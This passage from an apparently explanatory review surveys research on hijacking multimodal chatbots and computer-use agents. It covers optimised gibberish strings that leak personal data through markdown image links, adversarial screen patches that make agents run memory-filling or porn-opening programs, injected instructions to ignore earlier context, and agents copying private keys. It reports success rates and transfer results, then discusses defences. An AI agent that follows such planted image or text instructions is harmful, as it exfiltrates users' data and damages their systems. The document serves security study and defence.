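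The experiments ended with the model's text, so no email was deleted and no flight was booked. For the email calls, a script searched the text for a tag with the right function name and then checked the arguments. For the flight, it looked for the opening phrase of the request and tried to read what followed as JSON. For the leak, it looked for the beginning of the attacker's link. The email check used Beautiful Soup, a library designed to cope with badly formed web pages, so it may have accepted calls that a stricter program would reject. A real assistant might also ask the user for confirmation or lack permission to run the call. Attacks can succeed much less often at causing an action than at producing the text for it. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer from screenshots, and reported success rates of 84.5% for producing the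 attacker's text and 20.3% for causing the intended effect.

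## Later attacks on agents, and defences, 2024 to 2026

After 2023, researchers tried similar attacks on other models and on agents that execute a model's output. They found that an adversarial image can make an agent run real commands if the agent uses the model the image was made with, but the image seldom works on other models.

### Optimised text reaches commercial chatbots

*Imprompter*, from October 2024, focuses on leaking the conversation. This time Fu and colleagues mainly optimised text. Their method produces a string that looks like multilingual gibberish, which an attacker could post on a prompt-sharing site. In their example, a job applicant pastes the string into a chatbot with a cover letter, hoping to get the letter polished. The applicant gets an empty reply, but the chatbot has leaked their personal details through a markdown image link.

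Fu and colleagues optimised the strings on open models, then tested them on two commercial chatbots from the same developers, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. They didn't know exactly which weights the products used, but assumed they were close to the open releases. On LeChat, the best string produced a valid link in all 25 test conversations. The links contained 41% of the personal details in the conversations, and their precision, the share of leaked items that were personal data from the conversation, was 70.4%. The paper's introduction gives the precision as 80%, but that matches the result for the open model (79.8%). A plain English instruction was more precise (80%) but produced a valid link only 44% of the time, so the optimised string leaked about twice as much overall.

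The results on ChatGLM were inconsistent. One string produced valid links 96% of the time, but none contained personal data. Another captured 63% of the personal details, compared with 17% on the open model. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM runs a larger and substantially different model. These tests show that an attacker can prepare a text attack on a published model and use it against a product built on a closely related one, but they are weak evidence that such attacks transfer to unrelated models.

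Fu and colleagues couldn't run this test with images because they found no commercial product that accepted images and met their three requirements: open weights from the same model family, a tool that can open any web address, and a model small enough for their hardware. They instead built their own agent on PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model.

They optimised six images and tested them on 100 new conversations. The images produced a valid link 82% to 88% of the time, and 73% to 86% of the words in those links came from the conversation. These results were far better than those of the inconspicuous images of 2023, but the new images were much more distorted, with an SSIM of 0.58 to 0.79. The task was also different, since the model had to pick out keywords instead of copying a whole question exactly. The noise was hard to see in one image, a photo of frosted donuts with a blurred background,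 so an attacker can make the distortion somewhat less noticeable by choosing the right picture.

### Images on an agent's screen

A computer-use agent takes its own screenshots, so any picture on the screen can reach the model without the user doing anything, whereas a chatbot user has to upload a picture or at least ask about one. Aichberger and colleagues exploited these screenshots with what they call malicious image patches, which an attacker could place in a social media post or a desktop background.

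The researchers attacked an agent running on the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. A screen parser first marks the buttons, text and pictures in each screenshot with numbered boxes. The agent's software then resizes the screenshot and gives it to the model, which writes a short Python program for the software to run.

The attacker controls only the patch, about a seventh of the screen, and can't compute gradients through the parser. Aichberger and colleagues therefore ran the parser first, then optimised the patch in an area of the marked screenshot without boxes. They replaced the resizing step with a differentiable approximation. The targets were two complete programs, one that fills the computer's memory with junk (33 tokens) and one that opens a pornographic website (52 tokens).

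A patch optimised on one user request and one screenshot also worked on 57% to 100% of new requests when the model always chose its most likely next token, but it never worked on a new screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues overcame this limit by optimising patches on combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. These patches worked on new combinations every time when the model chose its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose tokens with normal randomness. With a different screen parser, success without randomness fell to between 40% and 98%, depending on the target and setting.

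They also let the agent open a browser and find the social media site on its own before it saw the patch. On new screenshots, the patches then triggered the two programs 67% and 42% of the time, again without randomness.

The new screenshots were fairly similar to the old ones. Icons moved and different posts appeared in the feed, but nothing covered the patch, and the attacker's post always came first. Aichberger and colleagues counted a success when the model wrote the exact program, reasoning that the agent's software would run it directly.

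### Images rarely work on other models

Next, Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, and it hijacked each of them at least nine times out of ten. The patch failed on a fourth version they had left out, the 90-billion-parameter base model, though it made the target program slightly more likely. The three other versions included the instruction-tuned version of that same model. A patch that can't transfer between models this similar has little chance against an unrelated one.

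Other experiments also showed that these attacks transfer poorly to new models. In the later version of *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues made single images that worked on several models, but success on a held-out model was 0%, even when they optimised on two others. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, cited by Aichberger and colleagues, found that image jailbreaks fail on models that weren't used to make them. Javier Rando and colleagues found the same limit in models that combine images and text early in processing.

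Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a partial exception in *MIRAGE*. Their attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls a region of about 300 by 300 pixels on an otherwise trustworthy web page. An image generator produces a natural-looking picture for that region, and the attack then perturbs the picture's darkest pixels. The goal is to make a web agent take a particular next step, such as clicking a button in the advertisement. On 163 tasks with screenshots of real websites, the attack succeeded 70% to 97% of the time against four open models whose weights the attacker had.

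On models the attacker had not used, average success was 10.5%, including 8.4% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models that newer versions have since replaced. Chance probably explains little of this, because other attacks in the same comparison scored as low as 1.8% and 1.6% on these two models. But making an agent click a button is much easier than making it output a 52-token program, since the agent only has to name the right action and element.

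The attacker in *MIRAGE* also knows more than a real advertiser would. Dai and colleagues optimise each image for a known page and a known user request, so their results don't show that an image optimised for one request works with others. They acknowledge that the attack gets weaker when the agent uses a different screen resolution.

Poor transfer between models need not stop an attacker if many people use the same open model. An attacker can also optimise one image for several popular models at once. There is currently no good evidence that optimised images work reliably against a closed model with no related open model.

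### Readable instructions do about as well

An attacker without a model's weights can simply write the instruction in the picture. This failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT in 2023, but newer models sometimes comply. Dai and colleagues placed readable text in the same region of the page as their optimised images and compared the success rates:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average over six models |
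|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 13.5% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Instruction to ignore the earlier context | 1.8% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| Image optimised on another model | 8.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% |

The text attacks need no gradients, while an optimised image took about an hour to compute on average. On one open agent, a readable instruction worked 44% of the time. Against a closed model, optimising the pixels works hardly more often than writing the instruction out.

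The advantage of the optimised image is that people are less likely to notice it. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their attack, *MIRAGE*, and one with a rival attack, and asked which looked malicious. The participants picked the *MIRAGE* screenshot in only 22 of 300 comparisons. Most of the rival attacks put visible text on the page, so the comparison favoured *MIRAGE*, and it doesn't show that people would accept the image if they saw it alone.

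### From written commands to a changed computer

All of these experiments scored what the model wrote or which step it chose. In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues also checked whether the attack changed anything on the computer. They tested five open models in agents that could run commands in a terminal. The attacker's 15 goals included copying a private key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a network service. They combined each goal with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, which gave 120 cases per model and 600 in total. They optimised the patches separately for each model, so the experiment didn't test whether a patch transfers between models.

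| Model | Wrote the attacker's text | Produced an accepted action | Changed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

In one successful case, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted, and then went back to installing the program the user had requested. The attack left the user's task intact, which was a goal of Fu and colleagues' earlier attack.

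The average of 20.3% depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 successes. Without it, the rate falls to 11.5%. The setting also favoured the attacker, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal. An agent that was only reading a web page would have to depart much more abruptly from its task.

The action parser, the software that turns the model's text into clicks and commands, can't account for the whole drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues measured the first rate on stored screenshots and the second in live sessions, where a browser rendered the page and could slightly change the pixels. In some failed cases, the model had written the target text in the offline test but produced only a stray click in the live one.

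Many of the remaining attacks failed because of the agents' own errors. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting. These errors would also disrupt ordinary tasks, and developers are trying to remove them, so a low rate of real damage in these agents is poor evidence that better agents will be safe. Capability isn't the only factor, though, since the smaller Qwen model was four times as vulnerable as the larger one.

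The patches were also very sensitive to position. In a separate test, a patch in its original place produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts. When Liu and colleagues moved it to eight nearby positions, all 96 attempts failed. An attacker who can't predict the page layout would need a patch optimised for many positions, and Bailey and colleagues had found these much weaker than patches optimised for a single position.

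### Defences

The best-tested defence is to remove the channel the attacker needs. Fu and colleagues reported the LeChat leak to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Four days later, Mistral stopped the chatbot from displaying external markdown images, and Fu and colleagues confirmed that the fix worked. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, wrote that all chat interfaces should do the same. This defence closes only one channel, but it doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it works equally well against readable text, gibberish and adversarial images.

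Meta's assistant was more restrictive because its software removed any web address the model generated. This is one reason Fu and colleagues tested Llama on their own agent. They warn that such limits make agents less useful. Few people would want an email assistant that can't send or delete email, for example, even though it would be safe from three of the five original attacks.

When a tool can't be removed, the software can ask for permission before using it. Fu and colleagues recommended strict authorisation in 2023, and Dai and colleagues advise users to approve critical actions themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest special checks on commands that open a terminal, copy files, change settings or stop services. None of the three groups measured how much this helps. In *AgentHijack*, the user's own task needed the terminal, so approving terminal access would also have approved the attack.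 This suggests that broad permissions would not be enough, and that a useful check has to distinguish between actions within the same tool, such as writing a note and copying a private key.

Aichberger and colleagues propose, but did not test, a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. Because it never receives the screenshot, the adversarial pixels can't influence it directly. It should work well when the action is plainly unrelated to the request, such as deleting email after a question about a picture. It would be less effective against the attacks in *MIRAGE*, where a shopping agent clicks the wrong button on a shopping page.

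Another defence is to alter the image before the model sees it, such as by blurring, cropping or recompressing it. The failures after a change of position or resolution suggest that this could stop many existing adversarial images. However, an attacker who knows about the alteration can include it in the optimisation, as Aichberger and colleagues did with resizing. Dai and colleagues propose training on random sizes and crops to fix this weakness in their own attack. Blurring can also make the screen harder for the agent to read, a trade-off that Aichberger and colleagues leave to future work to measure.

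Developers could also try to make the model itself resistant to adversarial images, but progress has been slow even for simple classifiers. Bailey and colleagues cite a standard test on small images in which an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The best accuracy under attack on this test rose only from 65.9% to 70.7% between October 2020 and August 2023.

Aichberger and colleagues therefore advise people to avoid computer-use agents for now or to run them in a virtual machine that contains no sensitive data. The virtual machine limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it doesn't stop an image from hijacking the agent.
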